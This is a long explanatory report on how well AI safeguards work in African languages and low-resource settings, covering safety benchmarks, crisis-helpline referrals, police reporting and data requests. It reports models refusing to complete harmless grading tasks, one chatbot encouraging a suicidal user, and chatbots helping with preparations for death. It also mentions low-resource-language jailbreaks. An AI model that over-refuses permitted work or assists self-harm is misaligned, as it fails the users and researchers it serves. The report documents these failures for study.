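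*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), a newer and larger test, avoids part of this problem by having people correct the translations. It has the same two lead authors as the readiness report and covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. The amount of text available in these languages varies greatly: one web collection holds 2,400 megabytes of Swahili, 509 of Amharic, 88 of Oromo and 5 of Wolof. Oromo has about two-thirds as many speakers as Amharic but only about a sixth as much text.

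The AfriGuard test has about 1,000 prompts per language, based on about 250 local situations. Each situation has two harmful requests and two harmless ones, so a model cannot pass by reacting to the topic alone. In one situation, fraudsters pose as aid agencies serving refugees in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. A harmless request is for instructions on registering a charity there, and a harmful one is for a fake appeal for donations.

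Nearly half of the guard models scored about 53% or less at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones in African languages, where guessing would score about 50%. Most of the commercial general-purpose models did well, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 15 points lower than in English. The best open-weight model, at 90.6%, was a version of Alibaba's Qwen that researchers had trained further on African languages.

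Models were much worse at naming the type of harm. None reached 60% when choosing among ten categories, in English or in African languages, so language explains only part of the difficulty. They did worst on ethical and systemic risks, such as manipulation that breaks no law or sabotage of infrastructure. Existing English test sets rarely cover these risks, and the team included them partly on the advice of African policy specialists.

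### Missed harm and false alarms

A single score doesn't show whether a filter tends to miss harmful prompts or flag harmless ones. AfriGuard found that Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly erred by letting harmful prompts through, while the other guard models more often flagged harmless ones. A false alarm can leave someone who wants to register a charity in Goma without an answer because the request resembles fraud. As on social media, false alarms can outnumber misses because most messages are harmless.

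Each of the two errors can also hide the other. PolyGuard and CultureGuard, filters trained for several languages, missed more violations in English than in African languages, according to Abdullahi and colleagues. They may have missed fewer in African languages only because they flag unfamiliar text more readily. PolyGuard's overall score was lower than it would have been if it had flagged everything.

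Azime and colleagues found a similar problem in more advanced models while choosing one to grade answers for AfriGuard. Claude Fable 5 blocked or failed to complete 3% of its judgements on harmless English prompts and 11% on harmless African-language ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed all of its judgements on harmless prompts, but on harmful prompts it failed to complete 5% in English and 36% in African languages. These rates do not apply to everyday use, because a model that is grading reads sensitive requests one after another. They do show that safeguards can be too strict in a language as well as too lax, and that an overcautious model is hard to use for safety research.

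### Refusing, or failing to understand

A chatbot may fail to help with a harmful request in Wolof only because its answer is garbled. A researcher who counts only harmful answers would score this as a success, even though the model never detected the danger. Azime and colleagues call this "incidental non-assistance". To distinguish it from a real refusal, they had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, grade how each answer handled the risk separately from the quality of its language.

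| Model | Handling of risk, African languages | Handling of risk, English | Gap | Language quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 2.1 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 5.1 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 19.0 | 46.8 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 22.3 | 46.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.1 | 66.9 | 19.8 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 43.8 | 8.4 |

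AfriqueQwen3.5 9B scored 90.6% at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, but it handled risk well only about half the time when it had to answer. A good score at recognising harmful requests therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse them well.

OpenAI made both the grader and the highest-scoring model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which may have raised that model's score. Azime and colleagues had people check a sample of the grades, but using a grader from another company would have provided better evidence. They tried two other graders, but both blocked too many of the harmful prompts.

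A model that seems safe only because it writes a language badly is also unlikely to stay safe. If a developer improves a model's Wolof without adding safety training in Wolof, its garbled answers may become fluent and harmful. Meanwhile, harmless users get the same garbled text, so despite the apparent safety they don't have a working product. Counting refusals automatically doesn't solve the problem, because an existing multilingual refusal detector scored below 70 on African-language answers. The team trained a replacement that scored above 90.

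### Why checking a safeguard takes local people

Building refusals that work takes a lot of local help. For AfriGuard, three native speakers of each language judged whether each situation was realistic, labelled the prompts and checked the translations, supervised by a coordinator who also spoke the language. The 30 annotators and ten coordinators all lived in the countries concerned. They rejected few situations in most languages but about 15% of the Wolof ones, which had problems that only someone with knowledge of Senegal would have caught.

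Even with that care, AfriGuard is probably easier than real life. Grok 3 wrote the situations and prompts in English, Google Translate turned them into African languages, and people corrected the translations. The annotators' agreement score on whether Amharic prompts were harmful was 0.975, compared with 0.63 for the native speakers who labelled real Amharic tweets for *AfriHate*. The scores aren't fully comparable, because the tweet annotators had three labels instead of two, and AfriGuard annotators in languages with low agreement reviewed their answers before the final count. Still, the difference suggests that real users' messages, including veiled threats, are far more ambiguous than AfriGuard's prompts.

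Some evidence suggests that a company could avoid the need for native speakers by translating everything into English first. Lemofouet and colleagues cite work by Bell and colleagues in which translating text into English and then classifying it beat multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages. In UbuntuGuard, 11 of the 15 models also did better on African-language conversations when the rules stayed in English. A company can therefore probably write one set of rules in English and apply it widely, at least where translation works.

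Translation fails when the meaning depends on local usage. Tan and colleagues built LionGuard 2, a filter for Singapore, using local categories of harm and examples of Singlish, the local mixture of English with other languages. It outperformed commercial moderation services across 17 tests, but adding translated training data made it worse. Shukla and colleagues found that harms with several elements often change meaning in translation, so a filter no longer recognises them. A company also needs someone who speaks the language to judge whether its translations are good enough to rely on. When Abdullahi and colleagues set a cut-off for translation quality, they needed native speakers to show them where translations began to lose the meaning.

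Abdullahi and colleagues found only four expert native speakers to check items in UbuntuGuard, one each for Swahili, Igbo, Yoruba and Hausa, and each checked 20 items. They attribute this to a scarcity of such speakers. Yet AfriGuard recruited three annotators and a coordinator for each of the same four languages. UbuntuGuard's checkers were volunteers, while AfriGuard recruited through an African AI research network and paid more than the average local daily wage, with money from the Lacuna Fund and Google's charitable arm. For these languages, at least, UbuntuGuard probably lacked money and contacts rather than available experts. Experts may be harder to find for Ewe or Nyanja, which AfriGuard does not cover.

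The amount of data doesn't have to be huge either. Lemofouet and colleagues report that in Hindi, Paul and colleagues used 40,000 carefully filtered training examples to match the results of 200,000 unfiltered ones. The AfriGuard team trained a filter with 270 million parameters, small enough to run where computing power is scarce, that performed competitively with models up to 30 times its size. Further training on the team's examples also moved two small chatbots from garbled answers towards proper refusals.

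Researchers have built similar tests for other regions. Lemofouet and colleagues list IndoSafety for Indonesian and related local languages, Qorgau for Kazakh and Russian, and several for Singapore and India. For Southeast Asia, Shan and colleagues trained a guard model, SEALGuard, on prompts in nine languages, some of them collected locally. Its success rate at blocking attacks was 48% higher than Llama Guard's. Africa has fewer such resources, despite having more than 2,000 languages.

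### Which languages companies test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports tests of refusals in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Without standing instructions, the model gave a harmless response to 94.7% of harmful requests. With the standing instructions used on Anthropic's own website, it did so for 99.5%. It wrongly refused none of the harmless requests without those instructions and 0.3% with them.

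These are good results, but they are averages over all seven languages, so one language could be much weaker than the rest. For example, hypothetical scores of 97% in six languages and 80% in the seventh would average 94.6% if each language had the same number of prompts. Anthropic's card gives no breakdown that would rule this out.

The seven languages do not include Spanish, Portuguese, Indonesian, Bengali or any of the African languages in AfriGuard and UbuntuGuard. Also missing are Burmese, Amharic, Tigrinya, Tamil and Quechua, the languages in which social media moderation had gone wrong years earlier. The model may refuse well in all of these languages, since much of its training carries over, but the card provides no evidence either way.

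Anthropic tests the model's knowledge in many more languages than it tests refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 94.0% of questions correctly in a knowledge test that covers 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa (also called Nyanja). A second knowledge test covers ten Indian languages, of which only Hindi appears in the refusal test. So Anthropic can show that the model is knowledgeable in Tamil, but not that it refuses reliably in that language. This gap matters because a model that knows more in a language can also give more useful help to someone with bad intentions.

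Cost explains part of that gap. Global MMLU, the knowledge test, exists in all 42 languages and has fixed answers, while a refusal test needs people to judge whether a response would help someone do harm. Cost is a weaker excuse now that AfriGuard and UbuntuGuard are available online. The gap has little to do with institutions in Ethiopia or Nigeria, because Anthropic could run either test without needing anything from a government.

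The refusal tests also left out the filters that Anthropic runs around the model in production. Those filters also apply to a user in Addis Ababa, and they may catch some of what the model misses or flag harmless requests. They may be one reason Claude Fable 5 blocked 11% of the harmless African-language judgements in AfriGuard, while Anthropic measured almost no wrongful refusals by the same model in its seven languages. Providers also replace models faster than outside researchers can test them. Anthropic released the next version on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), only weeks after AfriGuard reported results for older models.

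### Which African languages are ready for safety tests

The readiness report asks which languages researchers should include in safety tests next. "Ready" here means ready for testing, not safe to use. Azime and colleagues ranked languages by four factors:

- **Resources.** How much text and other material for AI exists in the language.
- **Policy.** Whether at least one country where people speak it has a national AI policy. By their count, 12 of Africa's 54 countries had one.
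- **Performance.** How well existing models handle the language, especially in translation.
- **Speakers.** How many people use it, as a rough measure of its importance to society.

Fifteen African languages were rated fully ready, 10 mostly ready and 33 emerging. All the others, well over 1,900, fall into a fourth group that needs foundational support.

Ethiopia's languages appear in all four groups. Amharic and Somali are fully ready, the main variety of Oromo is mostly ready, Tigrinya is emerging, and Wolaytta needs foundational support. The country has a national AI policy, so the policy cannot explain these differences. It may bring money and oversight without producing text in Tigrinya. In the researchers' tests, GPT-4o often failed to answer Tigrinya and Oromo questions in the same language, sometimes replying in English.

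The bottom group is partly a product of the method. Languages missing from FLORES-200, a standard set of translated sentences for testing models, are placed there, except for Nigerian Pidgin. Nobody can measure performance in a language without a test, so it counts as unready, which gives developers of new tests a reason to leave it out again. The performance scores also come from older models such as Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4.1, so some languages may now belong in a higher group.

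AfriGuard's choice of languages follows the ranking closely. Seven of its ten languages are fully ready, two are mostly ready, and one, Wolof, is emerging. Starting with these languages is sensible because they have many speakers and enough annotators, but it means the best evidence comes from the languages where safeguards probably work best. Neither AfriGuard nor UbuntuGuard covers Tigrinya, the language of the region where Facebook's filters were missing during a war.

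### How much the gap has narrowed since 2023

In an early study from 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach got GPT-4 to comply with 79% of a set of harmful requests in low-resource languages, compared with less than 15% in high-resource ones. At about the same time, Deng and colleagues found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

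By 2026, the gap had almost closed for the best model in AfriGuard. GPT-5.6 Luna scored about two points lower on handling risk in ten African languages than in English, and Gemini 3.6 Flash about five points lower. These scores are not directly comparable with the 2023 results, because the early studies measured how often determined users got harmful answers, while AfriGuard mixes plain harmful requests with harmless ones and averages a grader's marks. A model that handles plain requests well may still give harmful answers to a persistent or deceptive user, and AfriGuard does not test mixed-language messages. However, the improvement is too large for these differences to fully explain.

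Smaller open-weight models still have a large gap between languages. Llama 3.1 8B scored 44 points lower in the African languages than in English, and Qwen3.5 4B scored 42 points lower. Developers with little money or computing power are more likely to choose models of this size, because they can run them on cheap hardware without paying for each request. A clinic or start-up in Ethiopia that builds its own chatbot may therefore get much weaker safeguards than someone in the same city who uses a leading commercial product.

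## What happens when a chatbot refers someone to a helpline or the police?

A chatbot that recognises that a user is suicidal or about to attack someone can refuse to make things worse, but the danger remains, and the provider may need to involve somebody outside the company. OpenAI shows users in distress the number of a local helpline and can alert a friend or relative they have chosen. It reports users to the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people.

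### How ChatGPT connects users to help

When OpenAI's systems detect signs of distress, the user sees a short message, such as "Help is available", with helplines they can contact in one click. ThroughLine, a company that maintains a directory of crisis services, supplies the numbers based on the user's location, as OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* explains. The message can also appear in response to web pages the user views in OpenAI's browser.

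The helplines are independent, and OpenAI neither sends them the conversation nor monitors the call. This protects the user's privacy, but it also means OpenAI doesn't learn from the helpline whether anyone answered. If a line has closed or its counsellors don't speak the user's language, OpenAI may find out only if the user returns and mentions it or ThroughLine rechecks the number. If a line is busy, OpenAI advises users to keep trying or switch to text or chat.

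Trusted Contact, a ChatGPT feature that OpenAI began to roll out in May 2026, can work without a helpline. An adult user names another adult, who has a week to accept the invitation. If automated systems later detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious risk, ChatGPT warns the user that it may alert the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the risk, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour. If they agree that it may be serious, the contact receives an email, text message or app notification. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the alert mentions that self-harm came up in a worrying way and links to advice on how to talk about it, but includes no part of the chat.

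The feature relies on a friend instead of a public service, so it is useful where public services are limited. But the user must have set it up before the crisis, and the reviewers must understand what the user wrote. OpenAI consults a network of more than 260 doctors in 60 countries, but does not specify in its announcement which languages the reviewers read.

Low enrolment could limit the feature more than any of this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in 20 has a trusted contact, detection and review succeed 60% of the time, and the contact responds in time in half of those cases. The feature would help 1.5% of users in serious danger. Perfect detection and review would raise that to only 2.5%.

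### Do chatbots give the right number?

In December 2025, a reporter for The Verge in London told several chatbots that he was thinking of hurting himself and asked for a crisis line. Only two got it right the first time (Hart, *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*).

| Chatbot | Response to a user in London |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gemini | Correct UK helplines |
| Claude, DeepSeek, Character.AI | US helplines, in some cases with a few foreign numbers or a question about location |
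| Meta AI | Refused repeatedly, then gave numbers for Florida when he left out self-harm |
| Grok | Refused, but pointed to an international suicide prevention association |
| Replika | Ignored the message, then gave UK helplines when he repeated it |
| Earkick, Therachat | US helplines only |
| Ash | A US helpline in the chat, with UK resources in a separate pop-up |

Britain has well-established helplines, so a lack of local services can't explain these failures. Missing location data can't always explain them either, because Meta AI and Claude both identified the user's location correctly when asked. The company behind Ash, a mental health app, told Hart it had recently updated its support processes to better serve users outside the United States. Meta blamed a technical glitch, and when Hart tried again, its chatbot guided him to local resources.

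The test was small and fairly easy. Hart wrote in English, stated the problem openly and asked for a number. When he used software that made him appear to be in other countries, ChatGPT and Gemini gave appropriate numbers for those countries too, but he did not list them. The results show that a provider can make a chatbot give numbers that suit the user's location, but not how well this works in Addis Ababa.

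An earlier Polish study, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, had worse results. Wojciech Pichowicz and colleagues tested 29 chatbots with messages that suggested a growing risk of suicide. They rated none of the chatbots adequate, 15 marginal and 14 inadequate, according to Scienceline. One answered "I think I will do it" with "It's great to see that you're determined!" Of the 23 that recommended emergency care, 18 first gave numbers for another country. Most of these numbers were American, according to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*. Even after the researchers specified their country, only slightly more than half of the chatbots gave the correct number, Pichowicz told Science in Poland.

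Giving someone the wrong helpline number can do more harm than giving none. Psychologists told Hart that somebody in acute distress may not have the energy to look for another number, and may take the useless answer as a sign that things are hopeless. Asking for the user's location first would avoid this, though it adds one question to the conversation.

A chatbot can give the correct helpline number in an answer that is otherwise unsafe. Transluce, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found in August 2026 that newer chatbots were better at identifying suicide risk, but that good and bad behaviour increasingly appeared in the same response. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that a chatbot might urge the user to seek support while also helping with practical preparations for death. A company that counted only how often its chatbot displayed a helpline would record that answer as a success.

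Chatbots also have to recognise a crisis before they can refer anyone. In *Between Help and Harm* (2025), Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues sent 2,044 messages from public mental health datasets to five models. GPT-4o mini, one of the five, also graded the answers, using rules written with psychologists. For messages about self-harm, it rated 1.2% of GPT-5 nano's answers and 17.5% of Grok 4 Fast's as harmful. All five models handled indirect signs of risk poorly and relied heavily on stock replies.

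Deciding when to refer someone is difficult partly because experts disagree about what a crisis looks like. When four experts sorted 206 messages into six types of crisis or none, any two chose the same category only about two-thirds of the time. They often disagreed about whether a message showed an anxiety crisis or no crisis. So even a chatbot that perfectly matched one expert's judgments would sometimes show a helpline when another expert would not, or fail to show one when another would.

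Such disagreements are likely to be larger in languages and cultures that researchers have barely studied. Lebese and Tsibolane (2026), in *AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots in Africa*, reviewed 52 studies of mental health chatbots, only one of which took place in Africa. They warn that a chatbot may fail to recognise distress expressed through isiZulu or Kiswahili idioms. The user would then see no helpline, even if the directory contained the right one.

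### Who answers the call

ThroughLine's *For Trust & Safety Teams* advertises verified helplines in 178 countries. If ThroughLine counts only sovereign states, that is all but fewer than 20 of the world's roughly 195 countries. The total does not show how many of them have a suicide line staffed at night. A helpline may open only during office hours, answer only in the main language of the capital, or specialise in another problem, such as domestic violence. Befrienders Worldwide, a single network of crisis helplines, is active in 48 countries, according to Hart.

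Figures on mental health workers give a better idea of how much help is available to someone referred to a helpline. The African region has fewer than two of these workers for every 100,000 people, according to Lebese and Tsibolane, compared with about 13.5 worldwide. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues cite an estimate that sub-Saharan Africa has less than one psychiatrist per 500,000 people, which would mean fewer than 200 in a country of 100 million.

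Trained volunteers can take helpline calls without psychiatrists, but in most African countries a caller who needs further care is unlikely to find it at the nearest clinic. WHO's *Progress report on the framework* (2025), which covers 47 African states, found that only seven were carrying out plans to make mental health care part of primary care. To be counted, a country had to meet at least four of five criteria, such as having medicines available at that level and training primary care staff. Sixteen states had a line for mental health in their health budgets. The 13 states that sent no survey data were counted as having neither, so the true numbers may be somewhat higher.

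Ethiopia reported both a budget line and money for its mental health policy, but it is not one of the seven states that have brought mental health into primary care. Even a kind and competent helpline counsellor might have no nearby service to recommend to a suicidal user in a small Ethiopian town.

Giving a Londoner an American number is an avoidable mistake, but a company that gives an Ethiopian the right number for an understaffed service has done its part. The remaining gap comes from the service's lack of capacity, over which governments have some choice. Lebese and Tsibolane cite the World Health Organization as reporting that mental health often receives less than 1% of national health budgets.

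Where nobody answers the call, the chatbot's own reply matters more. Many of the studies that Lebese and Tsibolane reviewed reported reduced anxiety or depression, but they also found that chatbots could not handle severe or complex cases. So a company can't assume that a supportive conversation will replace the missing counsellor in those cases, where users need one most.

### Where attempting suicide is a crime

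Attempted suicide is a crime in 24 or 25 countries, according to counts from 2023 and 2025. The totals probably differ partly because some countries punish attempts under religious law without naming the offence in their penal codes. The number has been falling, with Ghana and Malaysia abolishing the offence in 2023 and Kenya's High Court striking it down in January 2025. By the end of 2026 the total is probably no higher than 25 and may be a little lower. The lists have included Nigeria and Bangladesh, which together have about 400 million people. Nigerian law has allowed up to a year in prison for an attempt, although the government set up a task force in 2024 to prepare a repeal.

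In a country where attempted suicide is a crime, calling emergency services after an attempt may bring a police officer as well as an ambulance. The officer can question the patient in hospital, make an arrest or demand a bribe to drop the matter. Even if prosecutions are rare, the threat gives people a reason to hide an overdose until it is too late to treat. A chatbot that tells every user in danger to call the emergency number could expose some of them to arrest. Its advice may still be right for someone who will die without treatment, but the user should know about the risk.

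A helpline is usually safer because callers don't have to give their names. But OpenAI warns that some lines make exceptions to confidentiality when a caller is in immediate, clear danger. The counsellor will first try to work with the caller, but may then involve emergency services. Where attempted suicide is a crime, that exception can lead the police to the caller.

Telling the family carries different risks. Relatives may respond with care, but they may also lock the person up, throw them out or punish them for bringing shame on the household. In some cases a relative is the cause of the despair. Trusted Contact reduces this danger because users choose the contact and can pick a friend. OpenAI's parental controls offer less protection because the alert goes to the parent or guardian linked to a teenager's account. The alert leaves out the chat, but learning that a child may be in acute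 distress can be enough to provoke an abusive parent.

OpenAI's published approach is to notify the police about an imminent and credible risk to others, but to direct suicidal users to crisis services, professionals or people they trust. This approach avoids one of the worst outcomes, which is reporting a suicidal user to the police in a country that punishes suicide attempts.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge killings

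In the best-known case of a company not referring a user to the police, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a Canadian, in June 2025 but decided not to report her. She opened another account. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at their home in British Columbia. She then killed five students, a teacher's aide and herself at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, iNFOnews.ca reported.

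In a letter to Canadian ministers, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that an automated system detected the account and human reviewers then considered banning it and reporting it to the police (O'Leary, 2026). They banned the account but did not report it because they did not find "credible and imminent planning", which was the standard for a report.

In a lawsuit filed in San Francisco in September 2026, British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leadership refused. No court has tested this allegation, as Weichel (2026) notes in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*. OpenAI's account is that its reviewers read the chats and did not think they met the standard. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published the chats and refused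 to give them to the provincial government.

A weak local institution was not the cause in either case. Canada had capable police, but they never received a warning. A report might not have prevented the attack, since the police would have had to find enough evidence to intervene and then keep watching the attacker for months. The province's claim that one phone call "could have prevented the tragedy" is plausible, but the province's lawyers wrote it to win a case.

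The case also suggests that OpenAI had no established police contact, even in a rich country. On 12 February, two days after the killings, it asked British Columbia's government for an RCMP contact, according to a statement from the premier's office relayed by The Post Millennial. OpenAI could still have made a report in 2025, since anyone can telephone the RCMP. But a company that regularly handles such cases needs to reach an office whose staff know what a ChatGPT referral is and can check it quickly.

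### What changed afterwards

O'Leary promised the ministers that OpenAI would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, refer users to more helplines specific to their region, and improve its detection of banned users who return. The company had also loosened its criteria for police reports, which no longer require a user to have mentioned the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June.

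According to the letter, the work on these criteria dates from "several months" earlier, so OpenAI may have adopted some of the changes before the killings. If so, it apparently did not recheck the accounts it had already banned. Reviewing old cases would have been an easy way to find people who met the new standard but not the old one.

Looser criteria also produce more false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten ChatGPT users in a country will attempt a serious attack this year. A strict rule produces 50 reports and catches two of the ten attackers. A looser one produces 1,000 reports and catches six. The police get four more chances to stop an attack, but they also get 946 more reports about people who would not have attempted one. Canadian police could probably handle many of these cases with a conversation, but a small force might stop reading the reports.

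It is unclear how far OpenAI has kept its promises. British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that the company never made the promised reforms (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). OpenAI's April account of its safeguards includes the looser criteria but does not mention the Canadian contacts. In September, the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, was also asking the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

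OpenAI has asked a California court to dismiss dozens of claims by Tumbler Ridge victims and their families, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because they concern its police, schools, gun laws and mental health care. When claimants sued Meta in Kenya over deaths in Ethiopia, the company argued that the dispute belonged in US courts. Canadian courts could hear the Tumbler Ridge claims competently, so the families could still pursue them there. OpenAI's argument would be more damaging to claimants after a killing in Ethiopia, although US judges normally ask whether the foreign court offers an adequate remedy before they send a case there.

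### Which other countries have a contact?

OpenAI agreed to have direct contacts with Canadian police because Canadian ministers asked for them after eight people had died. Neither O'Leary's letter nor OpenAI's April account names another country with such an arrangement. Others probably exist, especially in the United States, but users and governments elsewhere can't tell whether their own police have one.

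Setting up a contact takes little work. A government has to name an office, and the company has to keep the address up to date and know which languages the office can handle. If a country with a competent police force has no contact, the reason is therefore mostly priorities, as it was when Meta answered its Ukrainian partners quickly and its Ethiopian ones slowly. Canada got its promise at a meeting with four federal ministers or their colleagues, after an attack that drew worldwide attention, and a smaller country may not get such a meeting.

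OpenAI also publishes too little to show where its reports go. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child exploitation reports sent to the US clearing house in the first half of 2026, but gives no number for police reports about violence. A count of police reports by country would show whether OpenAI ever reports threats in places like Ethiopia. OpenAI would need to publish these counts carefully, because a total of one might reveal whom it had reported.

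### How governments request chats

Police also ask OpenAI for data on people they already suspect. OpenAI (2026) set out its rules for these requests in a policy that took effect on 1 January. Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland fall under the company's Irish arm. Most others, including users in Ethiopia, fall under its US arm and US law.

US police need a subpoena, court order or warrant to get account details from OpenAI, and a warrant or its equivalent to read chats. Police from other countries have two main routes. OpenAI may accept their country's legal order if it would bind a local company and complying would be consistent with US law, international human rights norms and OpenAI's policies. Otherwise they have to ask through their government.

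Foreign police usually obtain data from an American company through a mutual legal assistance treaty, in which two countries agree to gather evidence for each other. The police send their request to a central office in their own country, which forwards it to the US Department of Justice. If US officials approve it, they obtain an order from a US court, and the data returns by the same route. Countries without a treaty can use letters rogatory, which are formal requests from one court to another, usually sent through diplomats. A few close US partners have agreements that let their police send orders directly to American companies.

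These steps protect users because a US official or judge examines the request before OpenAI hands over anything. They also favour states with trained lawyers and good relations with the US government. The US has legal assistance treaties with only a handful of African countries, including Nigeria and South Africa. In a country without a treaty, a detective investigating a murder faces the same obstacle as a secret police officer trying to find a journalist.

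OpenAI can disclose user data to police without legal process if it believes that disclosure is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. The officer has to describe the emergency, explain why there is no time for a court order and show how the data would help. OpenAI then has to decide whether to believe the account. In a country with a free press, it can check whether news outlets have reported a kidnapping or bomb threat. State control of the news makes it harder to confirm a real emergency and easier to invent a false one.

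OpenAI's figures show rapid growth in requests of every kind. The table combines its reports for the second halves of 2024 and 2025 with the totals on its transparency page for early 2026. Numbers in brackets show how many requests led OpenAI to disclose data, where known.

| Period | Account details | Content of chats | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
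| July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Requests to OpenAI for account details and for chats both grew about elevenfold in 18 months, but the total was still only about one request per million weekly users in the first half of 2026. In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to most ordinary requests but only one of the ten emergency requests. It may have blocked nine attempts to misuse the emergency exception, or turned away police who had real emergencies but incomplete forms. The published figures are not broken down by country or reason for refusal, so readers cannot tell which happened.

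Account details, such as a user's name, email address and payment information, can be more dangerous to a dissident than the content of a chat. If the police already have an anonymous pamphlet and believe that ChatGPT helped to write it, they need only the user's name.

OpenAI promises to notify users before it discloses their data, unless notice is illegal or would be dangerous or counterproductive. A journalist who receives notice may have time to find a lawyer or leave the country. A state that wants to prevent this can try to pass a law against notifying users, though OpenAI would still have to decide whether to obey it.

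The United States can also demand data in secret. OpenAI is allowed to publish only a range for the number of US national security requests it receives, which was 0 to 249 for the second half of 2025. Anthropic publishes its national security figures annually, after a one-year delay. A user in a country with dangerous police may therefore depend on the restraint of both their own government and the US government.

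### Reporting a threat or exposing a dissident

OpenAI's policy requires a human rights test when a government requests data. OpenAI also reports users to the police on its own initiative. It describes how investigators and mental health experts assess the danger posed by the user in these cases, but not how they assess the police who will receive the report.

The police can themselves be misusing the AI. In February 2026, OpenAI described a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help with a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same user had asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, which OpenAI took as evidence of a large and sustained police effort to suppress dissent. Refusal worked without help from any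 local institution, whereas a report to the local police would have gone to the organisation behind the campaign.

Threats by ordinary users are harder to handle. Suppose OpenAI's systems flag two chats in Amharic. In one, a man plans to attack a woman in his town. In the other, an activist writes that the governor "will pay for this" and asks how to gather a crowd outside his office. Both chats express anger and mention a person and a place. A reviewer who reads them in machine translation could easily mistake the activist's protest for a planned attack, and a government that already wants to arrest the activist would have no reason to correct the mistake.

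A simple model shows why the same evidence can justify a report in one country but not in another. Let *p* be the chance that the user is really dangerous, *a* the chance that the police would then prevent the harm, and *B* the amount of harm prevented. Let *q* be the chance that the police misuse the report, and *H* the harm they would do. A report does more good than harm if:

*p* × *a* × *B* > *q* × *H*, or equivalently *p* > (*q* × *H*) / (*a* × *B*)

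Suppose *H* is half as large as *B*. In a country with good police, let *a* be 0.5 and *q* be 0.002. Reporting is then worthwhile whenever the user has more than a 0.2% chance of being dangerous. In a country with weak and abusive police, let *a* be 0.1 and *q* be 0.2. The threshold rises to 100%, so even if the user were certain to be dangerous, the benefit of reporting would only equal the harm. These numbers are invented, but they show that one worldwide threshold can be too strict for Canada and too loose for a country whose police are dangerous.

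A provider cannot measure *a* and *q* precisely. Rule-of-law scores are a rough guide, but the same police force may protect a shopkeeper from robbery and torture an opposition leader. Police may also respond properly to a report of a planned school shooting but misuse a report of a threat against a government official, because only the second gives them a political reason to do so. A sensible policy would therefore consider the type of threat and who the target is, as well as the country.

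Never reporting threats to bad police can also be harmful, because the woman in the Ethiopian town may have no other protection. A company that stays silent because it distrusts the police has decided for her that the risk of involving them outweighs the help they could give. She might disagree if she knew about the threat, but OpenAI may not know who she is, and it has no published procedure for warning the target directly. If it doesn't report the man, it can still refuse his requests and close his account, but he would remain free to carry out his plan without ChatGPT.

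## What happens to reports of AI-made sexual images?

Child sexual abuse is the one area where AI companies have an established route to police forces around the world. US law requires American companies to report the child abuse images they find to the CyberTipline, wherever the user lives. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit, has run this clearing house since 1998. Because the duty covers users in every country, these reports probably reach far more countries than OpenAI's reports of violent threats. Adults whose faces appear in faked sexual images have no such clearing house and mostly have to pursue the platforms themselves.

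### From an AI company to a police desk

Suppose a man in Mozambique uploads a photograph of a girl to an AI image tool and asks it to undress her. The tool refuses, and the company files a report with NCMEC. A good report includes the photograph, the man's account details and the internet address he used. NCMEC checks whether it has seen the image before, labels it with details such as the child's likely age, and uses the internet address to work out the country. NCMEC has police contacts in 170 countries and territories, and Interpol forwards reports to some of the others. An officer in Maputo then has to open the report, trace the internet address to a person, and find out whether the girl is in danger.

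NCMEC classifies a report as a referral if it gives the police enough information to act on, and as informational if it contains too little or concerns a viral image that many people have already reported. NCMEC counted 14,837 referrals and 3,050 informational reports for Mozambique in 2024, and notes that most jurisdictions don't routinely investigate the informational ones. A careless report may therefore never be investigated.

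NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* names 12 companies whose reports mostly lacked the information needed to tell where the offence took place. Four of them are AI businesses: Amazon AI Services, Invoke AI, Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, and X.AI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Even an excellent police force can't act on a report that never reaches it, so the companies are responsible for this failure. It also seems fairly easy to fix, because NCMEC saw significant improvements from Amazon and X.AI within the first months of 2026.

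### What the AI reports contain

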